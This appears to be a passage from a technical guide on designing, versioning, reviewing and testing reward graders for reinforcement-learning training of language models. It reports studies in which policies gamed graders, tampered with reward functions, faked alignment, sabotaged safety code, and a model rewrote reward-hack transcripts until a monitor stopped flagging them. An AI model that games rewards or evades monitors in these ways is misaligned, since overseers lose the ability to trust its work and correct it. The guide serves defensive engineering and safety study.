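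Their results partly conflict with the claim that random errors are mild. Flipping each cited fact with a probability of 15% left the policies at 0.678 and 0.648, about as bad as with the grader that rewarded padding. Part of the reason is that each response involved ten facts, so a 15% chance per fact corrupted about 80% of rollouts. Judging severity from an error rate therefore requires knowing whether the rate is per fact or per rollout. In ten runs on a second implementation, the grader that rewarded padding always did some harm, but the size of the loss did not replicate. It was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally.

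### Precision or J

*Precision* is the share of rewarded attempts that are correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that practitioners have received conflicting advice, since Plesner and colleagues favor precision and Rad and colleagues favor J. The evidence in both papers is less clear-cut than that.

Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments don't establish a general preference. When they varied the two error rates separately, they applied each error to a whole group. Swapping the rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged (apart from format penalties), so the experiment could not show which error is worse. They also trained policies against two LLM judges, each of which accepted more than 90% of correct programs. The policy's score peaked at 0.704 with the smaller, less precise judge and at 0.871 with the larger one. This result gives some support for favoring precision,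 but there was only one run per judge, and the judges differ in other ways.

Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early, because more compute can't rescue a run with a J of 0 or less. They also warn that false positives are more dangerous than false negatives at the same J. With a J of 0.3, their model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. Their theory predicts the opposite late in training, when wrong answers should disappear faster if all the errors are false positives.

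The table of the strict and lenient graders suggests how both can be true. False positives weaken learning most while the policy is usually wrong, and this policy started with only 13% of its answers correct. False negatives matter more once the policy is usually right. This might also explain why the study of grade-school word problems, according to Arunkumar and colleagues, found false negatives more damaging, though nobody has tested this explanation.

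J is a sound summary of random errors. Neither number offers much protection against an error that the policy can trigger, because both are measured on the outputs that the policy produces today. It makes sense to remove triggerable false positives first, even if that means rejecting some correct work, and then use J to compare the remaining graders. Arunkumar and colleagues similarly advise erring on the pessimistic side. In their main experiment, overgenerous graders did 2.3 times as much damage as overly harsh ones for the same amount of ranking error, although that ratio is imprecise.

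### How far the evidence reaches

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters.

The reliance on Qwen is a serious weakness because some Qwen models improve under almost any reward, so a rise in their benchmark scores is poor evidence that the grader works. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Memorisation may partly explain this. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

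Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agentic tasks as of September 2026. The developers of the agentic runs described earlier found many bugs, but they mostly fixed them as they went and did not train a second policy with the bug left in. The triage questions should still apply to agents, which have more ways to trigger an error, but the thresholds and effect sizes from arithmetic may not.

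### What else the rewarded behaviour might teach

A reward bug can affect more than a model's accuracy on the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to cheat affects a model's wider behaviour. They gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, either in synthetic training documents or in its prompt. Then they trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the hacks worked there.

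The model learned to hack the tests and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

The experiment shows that reward hacks can lead to broader misalignment, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose vulnerable environments. The result of one remedy they tested is useful for triage. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked, but most of the broader misalignment disappeared. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether the behaviour counted as cheating.

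Zhang notes that ordinary false positives lack this element, since the wrong programs look like honest attempts that happen to pass. A weak test and an overwritable test file might therefore deserve different responses even if they cause the same number of false positives. That inference is plausible, but Zhang's experiment did not measure misalignment.

Models can also learn odd habits from false negatives. When Egashira and colleagues made their grader reject every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models recovered much of their accuracy, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have missed these changes.

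The table applies the four questions to bugs like those in the earlier sections. The priorities are judgements, and a measured rate could change any of them except the last.

| Bug | Direction | Can the policy trigger it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects a fraction followed by a full stop | False negative | It can learn to avoid it | Fix before the next run |
| Relative tolerance accepts 10,001 for 10,000 | False positive | Only on tasks with large answers | Fix before the next run; count near misses now |
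| Tests for one exercise accept a wrong program | False positive | Only on that exercise | Repair or drop the exercise |
| Judge accepts a lone colon | False positive | Yes, on every task | Stop the run |
| Policy can write to the file that holds its reward | False positive | Yes, and doing so is tampering | Stop the run, even with no known cases |

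## How to specify and version a reward

Nobody can tell whether a verdict is wrong without knowing what the grader should have done. In the Math-Verify thread described earlier, a user wanted 100/3 to match a reference of 33.3, and the maintainer decided against it. Both positions are reasonable, but a team that trains on such answers has to pick one and write it down. A *grader contract* is the written statement of which inputs a grader must accept, must reject or may decline to judge.

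### The grader contract

A contract can be short. This one covers problems whose answer is a single number:

```
Contract: numeric-answer, version 3

Reads       the last \boxed{...} in the answer, never the chain of thought
Format      one integer, decimal or fraction of two integers, up to 40 characters
Ignores     outer spaces, dollar signs, a final full stop, commas between thousands
Accepts     exact reference (10000, 1/3):  the same value only
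            rounded reference (33.3):      within half a unit of its last digit
Rejects     any other value or format; an empty box; no box
No verdict  missing or unreadable reference; grader crash; timeout; lost worker
```

Under this contract, 12/36 matches 1/3, and 10,001 does not match 10,000. The answer 100/3 matches the reference 33.3 because they differ by about 0.033 and the allowance is 0.05. The answer 33.34 also matches, but a stricter team could prevent that by storing the exact reference. The dataset has to mark each reference as exact or rounded, because a value like "2.5" could be either.

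The limits on format and length also simplify error handling. The checker can compare two fractions with integer arithmetic, so the policy can't cause a timeout by writing an expression that a symbolic algebra system is slow to process. If a timeout still occurs, the machine almost certainly caused it. However, the checker rejects "12 cm" even if 12 is right, so the prompt has to specify a bare number.

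Xin sorts rewrites of an answer into three classes that a reward's contract can also use: those that keep the meaning, those that change it, and those the designer must choose how to treat, such as rewrites involving units or words around the answer. If the contract omits these choices, checkers can treat the same answer very differently. Xin's four checkers all behaved as designed, yet their acceptance rates for some answers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100%.

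For a coding task, the contract consists of the task description and the hidden tests, and the two have to agree. When Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, they followed the rule that if a hidden test checks behaviour the reference patch adds, the description must state that behaviour, but not how the patch implements it.

One task was to list the applications on a Mac. Agents followed the description and reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. No agent had solved the original task, and all five systems solved it once the description included the missing rule. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, checked each such edit by writing a solution from the new description. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed.

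### When grading fails

The sandbox crashes scored as 0 and Open-R1's default reward of 1 showed that neither number is safe when grading fails. The grader should instead return a third outcome with a reason attached:

```
{"verdict": "none", "reason": "reference_unreadable", "reward": null}
```

The trainer's response should depend on the reason.

| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| A worker or sandbox failed, or a loaded machine timed out | Grade the saved output once more, then leave the rollout out |
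| The reference is missing or unreadable | Leave out the whole group and suspend the task until someone repairs it |
| The grader crashed on a valid reference | Leave the rollout out and save the input as a test case |
| The policy's output is malformed, or its program never ends | Reject the attempt, because grading did not fail |

Excluding rollouts that have no verdict, as the iCoder-27B team did, can still bias training. If long attempts are missing verdicts more often, the policy learns less from them, so teams should track the share of rollouts with verdicts by task type and length.

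A run also needs a failure threshold at which it stops. *Halt after max_consecutive_errored_rollouts* (rasdani, 2026) proposed that the training framework prime-rl halt by default after ten failed rollouts in a row. That would catch a complete sandbox outage but miss a partial one. If 16% of rollouts fail independently, a share similar to that in the KAT-Coder run, the chance that any given ten all fail is about one in 90 million. An alarm on the failure rate would catch a partial outage.

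### What to pin and record

Reproducing a score requires the software, data and settings that produced it. A *digest* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change.

| Item | What to record | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Commit and full configuration | Two configurations of one library can disagree on half of the inputs |
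| Parser and runtime | Exact versions, including indirect dependencies | An installer picks a newer release |
| Test image | Digest of the container image | Someone reuses the image's name for new contents |
| Reference data | Digest of the file and an identifier for each task | Someone corrects or reorders the file |
| LLM judge | Dated model version, prompt and sampling settings | The provider moves a general name to a new model |
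| Reward weights | The whole formula, with penalties and defaults | Someone edits one line of arithmetic |
| Environment SDK | Version of the library that runs the environment | An upgrade changes a default, as in TRL |
| Limits | Time, memory and processors | The team moves to other machines |

Parser versions are easy to overlook. Xin pinned the version of ANTLR, a dependency of one of the parsers, because the checkers behaved differently with other versions.

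Time limits also affect scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on terminal tasks in two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The scores differed by about 20 points under the standard time limit, but most of the gap closed when the agents had up to 32 times as long.

Some tasks change without anyone editing them. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, 12 had broken because a package, website or other outside resource had changed. The team removed such dependencies where it could and pinned the rest. It also reruns the reference solutions to detect new breakage, because the cheaper models it tried as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this problem.

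An identifier should refer to an item's contents, not its position in a file. Rajan's repair program looked up incorrect patches by their position in a results file, but a later run had regenerated that file. The program then wrote tests against 20 patches, 19 of which differed from the ones Rajan had verified, without any error appearing.

The team can save the list once, in a file called a manifest, and write the manifest's digest into each rollout's record, so that even a run with millions of rollouts needs only one copy. The record should also contain the policy checkpoint, the raw output, the verdict and its reason, and each component of the reward before weighting. Saving the components lets the team recompute rewards with new weights without regrading the outputs.

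Published results need a similar record. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that includes the grader's identity, version, extraction configuration and coverage, with the evaluation grader named separately. It also includes both error rates, or J with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and adversarial tests for LLM judges. For the training run, the protocol calls for a trusted reward alongside the training reward, results from several seeds, and both the final and the best checkpoint. Its evaluation requirements include testing more than one model family and adding baselines with random rewards.

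The protocol is for research papers and has no separate entries for the test image, reward weights or resource limits, so an engineer should add them. The recommendation to release verdicts and code is especially useful because other people can then run a new grader on the same attempts.

### Versioning by behaviour

Many software projects use semantic versioning, in which the first part of a version number changes only when a release breaks the interface that other programs rely on. A bug fix changes only the last part. This numbering is misleading for reward code, because training depends on the code's verdicts as well as its interface, and a bug fix can change those verdicts.

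The original SWE-Bench Pro harness, for example, could not apply its hidden tests if the agent had edited one of the tests' data files. This made 44 runs by two models fail. Dan and colleagues changed the harness to restore those files first, and no run failed this way again. The same patch could now get a different grade, even though the harness's interface had not changed.

A safer rule is to treat any changed verdict as a breaking change, which a team can check by replaying stored rollouts:

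1. Take a random sample of recent rollouts, with everything the grader reads. For a coding task, that means the patch and a fresh copy of the test image.
2. Run the old grader twice. Differences between the two runs show how much its verdicts vary by chance, which matters most for LLM judges.
3. Run the new grader and count the changes in each direction.
4. Read the changed cases before releasing the new version.

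In this example, with invented figures, a team changes its numeric checker to ignore final full stops and compare integers exactly, then replays 10,000 rollouts.

| Old verdict | New: accept | New: reject | New: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept (4,000) | 3,970 | 30 | 0 |
| Reject (5,900) | 240 | 5,655 | 5 |
| No verdict (100) | 60 | 35 | 5 |

The new grader changes 370 verdicts, or 3.7%. Among rollouts with a verdict, the share accepted rises by less, from 40.4% to 42.7%, because some changes cancel out.

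The team reads all 30 newly rejected attempts. In 28 of them the answer is off by one, the error the team wanted the grader to reject. The other two are correct answers with a comma between thousands, which the contract requires the grader to accept. The team also reads 60 of the 240 newly accepted attempts and finds three wrong ones. Each has a second number in the box after the right one, so a policy could learn to list several guesses. Both problems should block the release, but accepting extra numbers is more serious than rejecting commas.

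A few changed verdicts can affect many more rollouts. The sample contains 1,250 groups of eight rollouts. If the changes fall in 190 of those groups, up to 1,520 rollouts, or 15% of the sample, would get a different advantage in GRPO.

If a replay of 10,000 random rollouts changes no verdicts, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 0.03%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In a run as large as DeepSeek's, that would be about 1,600 rollouts. The sample also goes out of date as the policy changes, so the team should refresh it and keep adding known exploits.

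Calling a release breaking means that no training run should receive it automatically and that its release notes should include the table of changes, not that the release is bad.

### Two repaired benchmarks

SWE-Bench Pro V2 and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are repaired versions of existing task sets. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and retired 89. In 228 of the repaired tasks, the main problem was a defect in the grading setup or container, and in 119 it was a requirement missing from the description.

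Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours, about two hours per task, judging the problems that automated audits had reported in 200 tasks. A later review of the whole set accounts for 340 of the 391 repairs, so the release probably took more than 404 hours of work.

On the 642 tasks in the new version, the reference patch always passes and an empty patch always fails. Those checks are necessary, but a wrong patch could still pass. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the repaired tasks and found 23 that accept a wrong patch. One of these patches stored the answers to the 16 tested queries. This fits how the engineers worked, since they retired 33 tasks with insufficient tests and repaired one, but generally did not write new tests. The new version is a better grader, but a team that trains on it would still need to strengthen the tests.

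For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of 89 tasks and ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. The ranking stayed similar, but individual scores changed by up to 12 points and positions by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks.

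The changes are too uneven for anyone to convert an old score into a new one by adding a constant. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a digest for every task and a public record of changes. The digests would also let people compare old and new results on the 61 tasks that stayed the same.

### Changing the reward during a run

A team may have to replace its grader during a long training run, either because it finds a bug or because the provider of a judge model withdraws the model. The advice here is based on how GRPO works, not on experiments that compare ways of switching graders.

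Reward curves from before and after a change to the grader are not comparable. In the illustrative example, average reward would rise by 2.3 points at the switch even if the policy had learned nothing. The team can mark the switch on the curve, regrade saved rollouts from earlier steps with the new grader, and plot the new scores. These show how the earlier policy would have scored, but not what it would have learned under the new reward. A separate evaluation grader that stays fixed throughout the run gives a better measure of progress.

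Less obviously, changing the grader during a run can leave a group of rollouts graded by two versions. Many trainers generate rollouts in parallel with the weight updates, so finished ones wait in a queue. Suppose a group contains eight identical correct answers, each followed by a full stop. If the old grader has rejected four and the new one accepts the other four, the same text receives advantages of −1 and +1. When the grader changes, the trainer should regrade or discard whole groups so that no group mixes versions.

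Anything the team derived from old scores needs the same treatment. For example, a filter may have removed tasks as unsolved because the old grader rejected correct answers. If the algorithm trains a second network to predict rewards, that network's predictions will also be out of date.

Continuing the same run is reasonable if the new grader mainly accepts correct answers that the old one rejected, and if the changes are few and scattered. *Forking* the run means starting a new one from a saved checkpoint, with its own name and manifest, while keeping the old record intact. A fork is better if the policy has begun to exploit the old grader, if the reward weights change, or if the run is part of an experiment. A team with enough compute can continue both branches for a while to measure the effect of the change. After a bug, the team also has to decide which checkpoint to use, because the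 policy in a recent one may already have learned bad behavior from the bug.

### What current tools support

OpenAI's *Graders* guide describes a grader API that covers much of what needs to be pinned. A developer defines a grader as a JSON object, which is easy to save and fingerprint. An image tag fixes the versions of 16 Python packages, judge models have dated names, and a combined grader includes its weights in a formula.

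The API handles failures less well. If a Python grader crashes or a judge returns something other than a number, the score is 0. OpenAI's *Graders* reference page lists 11 error flags that the test command returns with the reward. Someone who saves only the reward can't tell a crash from a wrong answer.

OpenAI is also withdrawing the service. From 6 January 2027, existing customers will be unable to start fine-tuning jobs, according to its *Deprecations*. Of the nine judge models in the guide, four had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 and a fifth has one of 11 December. A pinned judge can therefore expire if another company hosts it. The team should replay rollouts through the replacement while both judges still work, or use an open-weight judge and keep a copy of the weights.

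Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is a registry of environments, each a Python package that declares its dependencies. Prime Intellect's *Install & Use Environment* gives the command `prime env install will/wordle@0.1.3` for installing a fixed version. Without the version number, the command installs the latest version, so a training configuration should always include the number. The declared dependencies may still allow a range of versions, so the team also needs a lock file that lists the exact ones. The Hub's automatic checks cover code style, loading and a short evaluation, but don't compare a new version's rewards with those of the previous version.

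Prime Intellect's verifiers library now separates the taskset, which includes the data and scoring, from the harness and from the runtime where the rollout happens. All three belong in the manifest. Dan and colleagues found that the same model, Inkling, solved 84.1% of tasks in one harness and 91.6% in another. Prime Intellect says each rollout has its own trace, which is a natural place for the manifest's digest. The library's version also needs pinning, since Brown's *verifiers 0.4.1* (2026), released on 3 November, is still marked as beta.

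OpenEnv environments also depend on a container image, which the developer has to rebuild to update, so the package version alone does not identify the grader. A team considering another platform, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Gym or OpenReward, should check whether the platform can pin every item in the manifest, return "no verdict", and run an old grader on saved rollouts.

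## How to review a change to reward code

A reviewer of ordinary software mainly reads the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. For reward code, the diff leaves out much of the evidence, because the effect of a line depends on what the policy writes. The author of a change should attach four more things:

- the grader contract, including any edits to it;
- a random sample of stored rollouts with their old and new scores;
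- the exact input that the grader receives for several of those rollouts, printed in full;
- the highest-scoring attempts under the new version, including the submitted work.

The submitted work matters because a high score doesn't show whether the agent did the task. In one Avalon environment, agents had to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible tests for compiling shaders (small graphics programs) passed only if compilation failed. Zarov and colleagues found that refusing to compile anything accounted for about 80% of each of the top three scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best genuine driver scored 0.37. The team found such cases by rebuilding the work from each environment's three highest-scoring sessions and checking what it did.

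### Ten questions and a flawed reward function

Suppose a policy receives a ledger of 200 invoices, each with a four-digit number, and must list the ones that a company paid twice. The old reward was 1 for exactly the right list and 0 for anything else. An engineer proposes this replacement, with the description "partial credit for long lists":

```
def reward(rollout, task):
    text = rollout.transcript                   # was: rollout.answer
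    try:
        found = set(re.findall(r"\d{4}", text))
        missed = task.duplicates - found
        score = 1 - len(missed) / len(task.duplicates)
        if "double-checked" in text:
            score += 0.2                        # encourage careful work
    except Exception:
        score, missed = 0.0, set()
    return score, f"Missed: {sorted(missed)}"   # the policy sees this
```

The transcript contains the policy's reasoning, the output of its commands and its final answer. The policy can submit three times, and the last score counts.

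| Question | What it catches here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change fit the contract? | The contract covers only the final answer and has no bonus | A wrong contract or reference |
| 2. What exact input does the grader receive? | Reasoning and command output | A leak too rare to appear in the sample |
| 3. What do worthless answers earn? | 1.0 for printing the ledger or listing every invoice | Tricks that nobody thought to try |
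| 4. Which scores changed on stored rollouts? | Most 0s become 1.0 or more | Behaviour the policy hasn't learned yet |
| 5. What did the top attempts do? | Those with 1.2 contain "double-checked" | Cheating that scores no higher than honest work |
| 6. What happens when grading fails? | A missing reference gives a score of 0 | Failures elsewhere, such as a lost sandbox |
| 7. What does the policy see afterwards? | The invoice numbers it missed | Leaks through files or the network |
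| 8. Can the policy alter anything the grader trusts? | Nothing, if the reference stays outside the sandbox | Other code that copies the reference inside |
| 9. How do the parts of the reward add up within a group? | The bonus can decide every advantage | Later changes to the weights |
| 10. Which other environments share this code or rule? | The ban on grading the reasoning applies to all of them | Copies of the code in other repositories |

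The function's first fault is searching the whole transcript instead of only the answer. If the policy prints the ledger, every invoice number appears in the transcript, so the score is 1.0 before the policy has answered. A reviewer who reads only the diff might assume `transcript` contains just the answer, but one who prints an input would see the problem immediately.

Question 6 exposes three faults that depend on the data. If a ledger has no duplicates, the function divides by zero, catches the exception and scores the correct answer, "none", as 0. It also returns 0 if the reference is missing. If someone later stores the references as lists instead of sets, the subtraction fails and every rollout scores 0 without an error message.

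The bonus may have a large effect even though it is small. If eight rollouts all print the ledger and one also contains "double-checked", the scores are one 1.2 and seven 1.0s. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the rollout with the phrase gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. These are the same advantages as if one rollout had solved a hard problem and seven had failed. Reducing the bonus to 0.02 would leave the advantages the same, apart from the effect of any small constant in the denominator.

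Restoring `rollout.answer` fixes the first fault, but a policy can still earn 1.0 by listing all 200 invoices, because the score has no penalty for wrong entries. A rule against listing all 200 would still allow a list of 199. Zarov and colleagues recommend fixing the underlying property instead of one symptom. After they removed the solutions from the version history of one task set, 24 of 66 sessions used GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged 0.58, and the rest averaged 0.05.

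In the ledger task, the property to enforce is that wrong entries cost something. If F is the set of invoices in the answer and D the set of true duplicates, one suitable score is

$$\frac{2\,|F \cap D|}{|F|+|D|}.$$

With five duplicates among 200 invoices, listing every invoice earns 10/205, about 0.05. Listing three of the five duplicates and nothing else earns 6/8, or 0.75. The formula still needs a separate rule for a ledger without duplicates, where a correct empty list would give 0/0.

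The message to the policy also has to be removed. Once the function reads only the answer, the policy could submit an empty answer first, receive the complete reference, and copy it into the second submission. Returning only the score is much safer with three submissions, but with unlimited submissions the policy could test the invoices one by one.

Question 3 takes so little effort that reviewers can ask it of every change. In one Avalon chemistry environment, the task was to name the ingredients of a reaction, and answers were scored by their similarity to the true ingredients. Submitting the product as its own ingredient scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. Someone who knows a little chemistry could predict this without running anything, since a product shares most of its structure with its ingredients.

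### How much review catches

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its checks of environments before training found many problems in time to fix them but missed others. The company had not measured how effective the checks were.

By spring, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could vet them, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to judge each flag it raised. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It asked environment owners to test and fix their environments, and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before it could enter another run.

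During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The earlier process had either missed these problems or left them unfixed. The 10% figure does not measure the miss rate, because the company does not know how many faults remained undetected.

Human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct automated flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A sensible criterion would require evidence, such as a run showing that the suspected exploit earns no reward.

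Anthropic also tested what might happen without such controls by training a large model on 80 real environments that its monitoring or reviews had found to be hackable. In simulations, the model attacked infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. The company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the experiment concentrated faulty environments in one run, it supports having a review process but does not show how much damage a single missed bug would cause.

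Zarov and colleagues call the policy "the most thorough auditor" because rollouts exposed many bugs that the Avalon team's own checks had missed. They don't report how many bugs their pre-launch audit caught, so their experience can't show that reading rollouts is better than reading code. But some of the bugs would have been hard to find in a diff. For example, a reviewer could spot the silent fallback in the grader for programs built from scratch, but would also need to know that the sandboxing tool failed when run as root.

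Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective test in which an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful gain, since all of these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, but about two-thirds would have been missed again. Ordinary software is only a rough comparison for reward code, where reviewers may do worse because correct code can still depend on a wrong reference or a weak test suite.

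### Who approves a change

A developer can avoid the gap in ownership that Redwood Research suspects behind Anthropic's chain-of-thought exposure by giving three roles to named people:

- The *environment owner* is responsible for one environment's contract, references and grader.
- The *rules owner* is responsible for requirements that apply everywhere, such as keeping the policy's reasoning away from graders.
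- The *run owner* decides which version of the reward a training run uses.

Anthropic's new process partly addresses this by requiring rewards and environments to conform to an agreed specification and by using technical measures to reduce the risk of accidentally training on the chain of thought.

Enforcing a shared rule in shared code is better than asking every reviewer to remember it. The Avalon team's fix for repeat submissions reached 48 environments through one release of a common library. A mistake in the library would also reach all of them, so changes to shared code need more review.

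Automated tests can help enforce these rules too. Anthropic already runs such tests on infrastructure code, for example to check that two machines can't exchange network traffic if they aren't supposed to. An equivalent test for reward code would change only the reasoning in a stored rollout and check that the score stays the same. If an LLM judge assigns the score, the test has to allow for the normal variation in its scores.

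The rules below require more review for changes that could do more damage. They are a proposal based on the failures described so far, and a small team may have to combine some of the roles.

| Change | Review needed |
|---|---|
| Comments or documentation | One reviewer |
| Refactor, dependency upgrade, or logging that the policy can't see | One reviewer, and a replay in which no score changes |
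| New tasks for an approved grader | Environment owner, after the reference answers pass and worthless answers fail |
| Anything that changes a score or a reward weight | Environment owner and a second reviewer |
| The grader's input, failure handling or shared code | Those two and the rules owner |
| Any change to the reward of a live run | Everyone required above, and the run owner |

Nobody should approve their own change, so when an environment owner writes one, someone else needs to approve it. Refactors need a replay because a refactor reversed the sign of the reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment. During a live run, anyone who sees a problem should be able to pause training, but only the run owner should be able to put a new reward into use. Otherwise, an environment team could change an experiment by fixing a bug without telling the people who run it.

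### AI authors and AI reviewers

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that people review most of the nontrivial code that goes directly into its model development or infrastructure, but only some of its research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws and differences between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect. Researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently, so this check mostly covers infrastructure. Reward code often starts as an experiment, so a team should merge it into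 the reviewed codebase before using it in a production run.

Comparing a change's stated purpose with its effect would work well on the ledger function, because its description mentions partial credit but not the new input or the bonus. AI reviewers can also find problems next to the lines that changed. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product that assigns several agents to each change. Anthropic reports that it found an older type mismatch in storage software that silently wiped a cache of encryption keys. The ledger function would have a similar weakness if someone replaced its sets with lists.

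After Anthropic adopted this system, the share of its changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This figure doesn't measure how many bugs reviewers caught. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* recommends leaving the final decision to a person. By default, the AI's findings neither approve nor block a change, and a code owner still has to approve it.

Using one model as both author and reviewer is risky because the reviewer can repeat the author's mistake. If a model writes code that treats the whole transcript as the answer, a second copy may well miss the error. A model from another developer may help, but the gain could be small because leading models often make the same mistakes when used as judges. Running the grader on worthless answers gives evidence that doesn't depend on any reviewer's assumptions.

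An AI reviewer might overlook reward hacks that look like ordinary work. In Anthropic's tests, its training monitor did not reliably detect attempts that completed only the graded part of a task, or confident wrong answers that a grader model accepted. The tests covered rollouts instead of code changes, so they are only indirect evidence about code review.

The same tests suggest a problem with letting an AI author revise its work until an AI reviewer stops objecting. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still rated all of them as severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, the monitor no longer rated about 40% of them as severe.

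An honest author model has no such aim, and Anthropic considers the 50-edit test unrealistically adversarial for its own training. Still, Anthropic's guide to AI review describes a loop in which Claude resolves comments and failing checks until only the code owner's approval remains. By then, a lack of comments from the AI reviewer is weaker evidence that the change is sound than it was on the first draft. A fresh review by a person or model whose comments the author hasn't seen would be more informative.

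Review matters more if a model helps write the reward for its successor. In its April report, Anthropic considers a related risk, that a model poisons its successor's training data. It rates data review and monitoring as only a weak safeguard, because automatic filters cover much but not all of the data and people only spot-check it. The company relies more on having seen essentially no sign that Mythos Preview has a motive to do this. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report still lists such poisoning as one of eight risk pathways.

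Reward code could be easier to sabotage than training data because a single line can affect millions of rollouts, but it could also be harder because that line stays in the repository, where anyone can inspect it and replay its effects. On present evidence, an innocent mistake is much more likely than sabotage, and the same precautions address both. A person should approve the contract and read a sample of the changed verdicts. The change record should name the model that wrote the code, so that the team can find the model's other contributions if this one turns out to be faulty.

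## How to test a grader before training

Code review depends on a person noticing a fault, whereas a test runs the grader on attempts whose correct verdict is known or can be worked out, and counts the mistakes. It makes sense to start with tests that need only an ordinary processor, which can cover every task, and to save tests that need model calls, human labels or a training run for graders that pass the first ones.

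### Reference answers and worthless attempts

The first test is to submit each task's reference solution and check that it receives full reward. The solution has to go through the same code path as a rollout, because calling the comparison function directly skips the parser. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, built tasks in which an agent reconstructs scientific software from examples of its inputs and outputs. The original software had to run through the same interface as the agents' programs and give reproducible results. About 20% of the candidate workflows failed this check or another automatic one.

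Running each reference once can miss an unreliable test, and so can running it ten times. A reference that fails at random 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten runs.

The second test submits *stubs*, which are attempts that do none of the work. They should earn almost nothing:

```
for task in tasks:
    assert grade(task, submit(task.reference)) == 1.0
    for stub in (empty, echo_prompt, always_yes, always_no, coin_flip):
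        scores = [grade(task, stub(task)) for _ in range(200)]
        assert mean(scores) <= 0.05, (task.id, stub.__name__)
```

Only the coin flip needs 200 repeats. The check applies to each task separately because a few bad tasks barely change the average. If 10 tasks out of 500 give an empty reply full reward and the rest give it zero, the average reward is only 0.02.

In the Avalon run, testing the grader before training with a stub that rejects everything would have shown how much reward the always-failing shader compiler could get. Zarov and colleagues now include such stubs in their environments' tests.

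Some scoring formulas reward guessing, like the one in the cryptography environment that multiplied the pass rates on valid and invalid cases, p and q. A stub that accepts each case with probability a, without reading it, has on average p = a and q = 1 − a. The product and Youden's J are then

$$p \times q = a(1-a), \qquad p + q - 1 = 0.$$

The product is 0 for a stub that always accepts or always rejects, so testing with those two stubs would not expose the flaw. It peaks at 0.25 for a stub that accepts at random half the time. J is 0 for every value of a, and it is also 0 for the always-failing compiler, however many cases expect failure.

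A guesser's J is 0 only on average. With ten valid and ten invalid cases, a coin flipper's J has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Replacing negative scores with 0 raises the coin flipper's average to about 0.09, so it is better to keep the negative scores or add more cases.

Scores for numerical predictions have a similar problem if zero is set at too large an error. Suppose a score runs from 0 at an error of 20 to 1 at an error of 5. A stub that always predicts the average and has an error of 8 would earn 0.8. Zarov and colleagues instead set zero at the error of the trivial baseline. When many cases have an obvious answer, they scale the credit for those cases by the pass rate on the rest.

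Better stubs use the information available to the policy. Li and colleagues tested three programs that only replay outputs from public examples. The first returned the most common output, the second returned the output for the nearest input, and the third chose the output that best matched the hidden answer. On average, these matched 34%, 38% and 44% of the output fields, so a reward proportional to matching fields would have given them substantial rewards. The team required a complete match and kept a task only if all three programs failed. Without that check, replaying solved 6.8% of the tasks.

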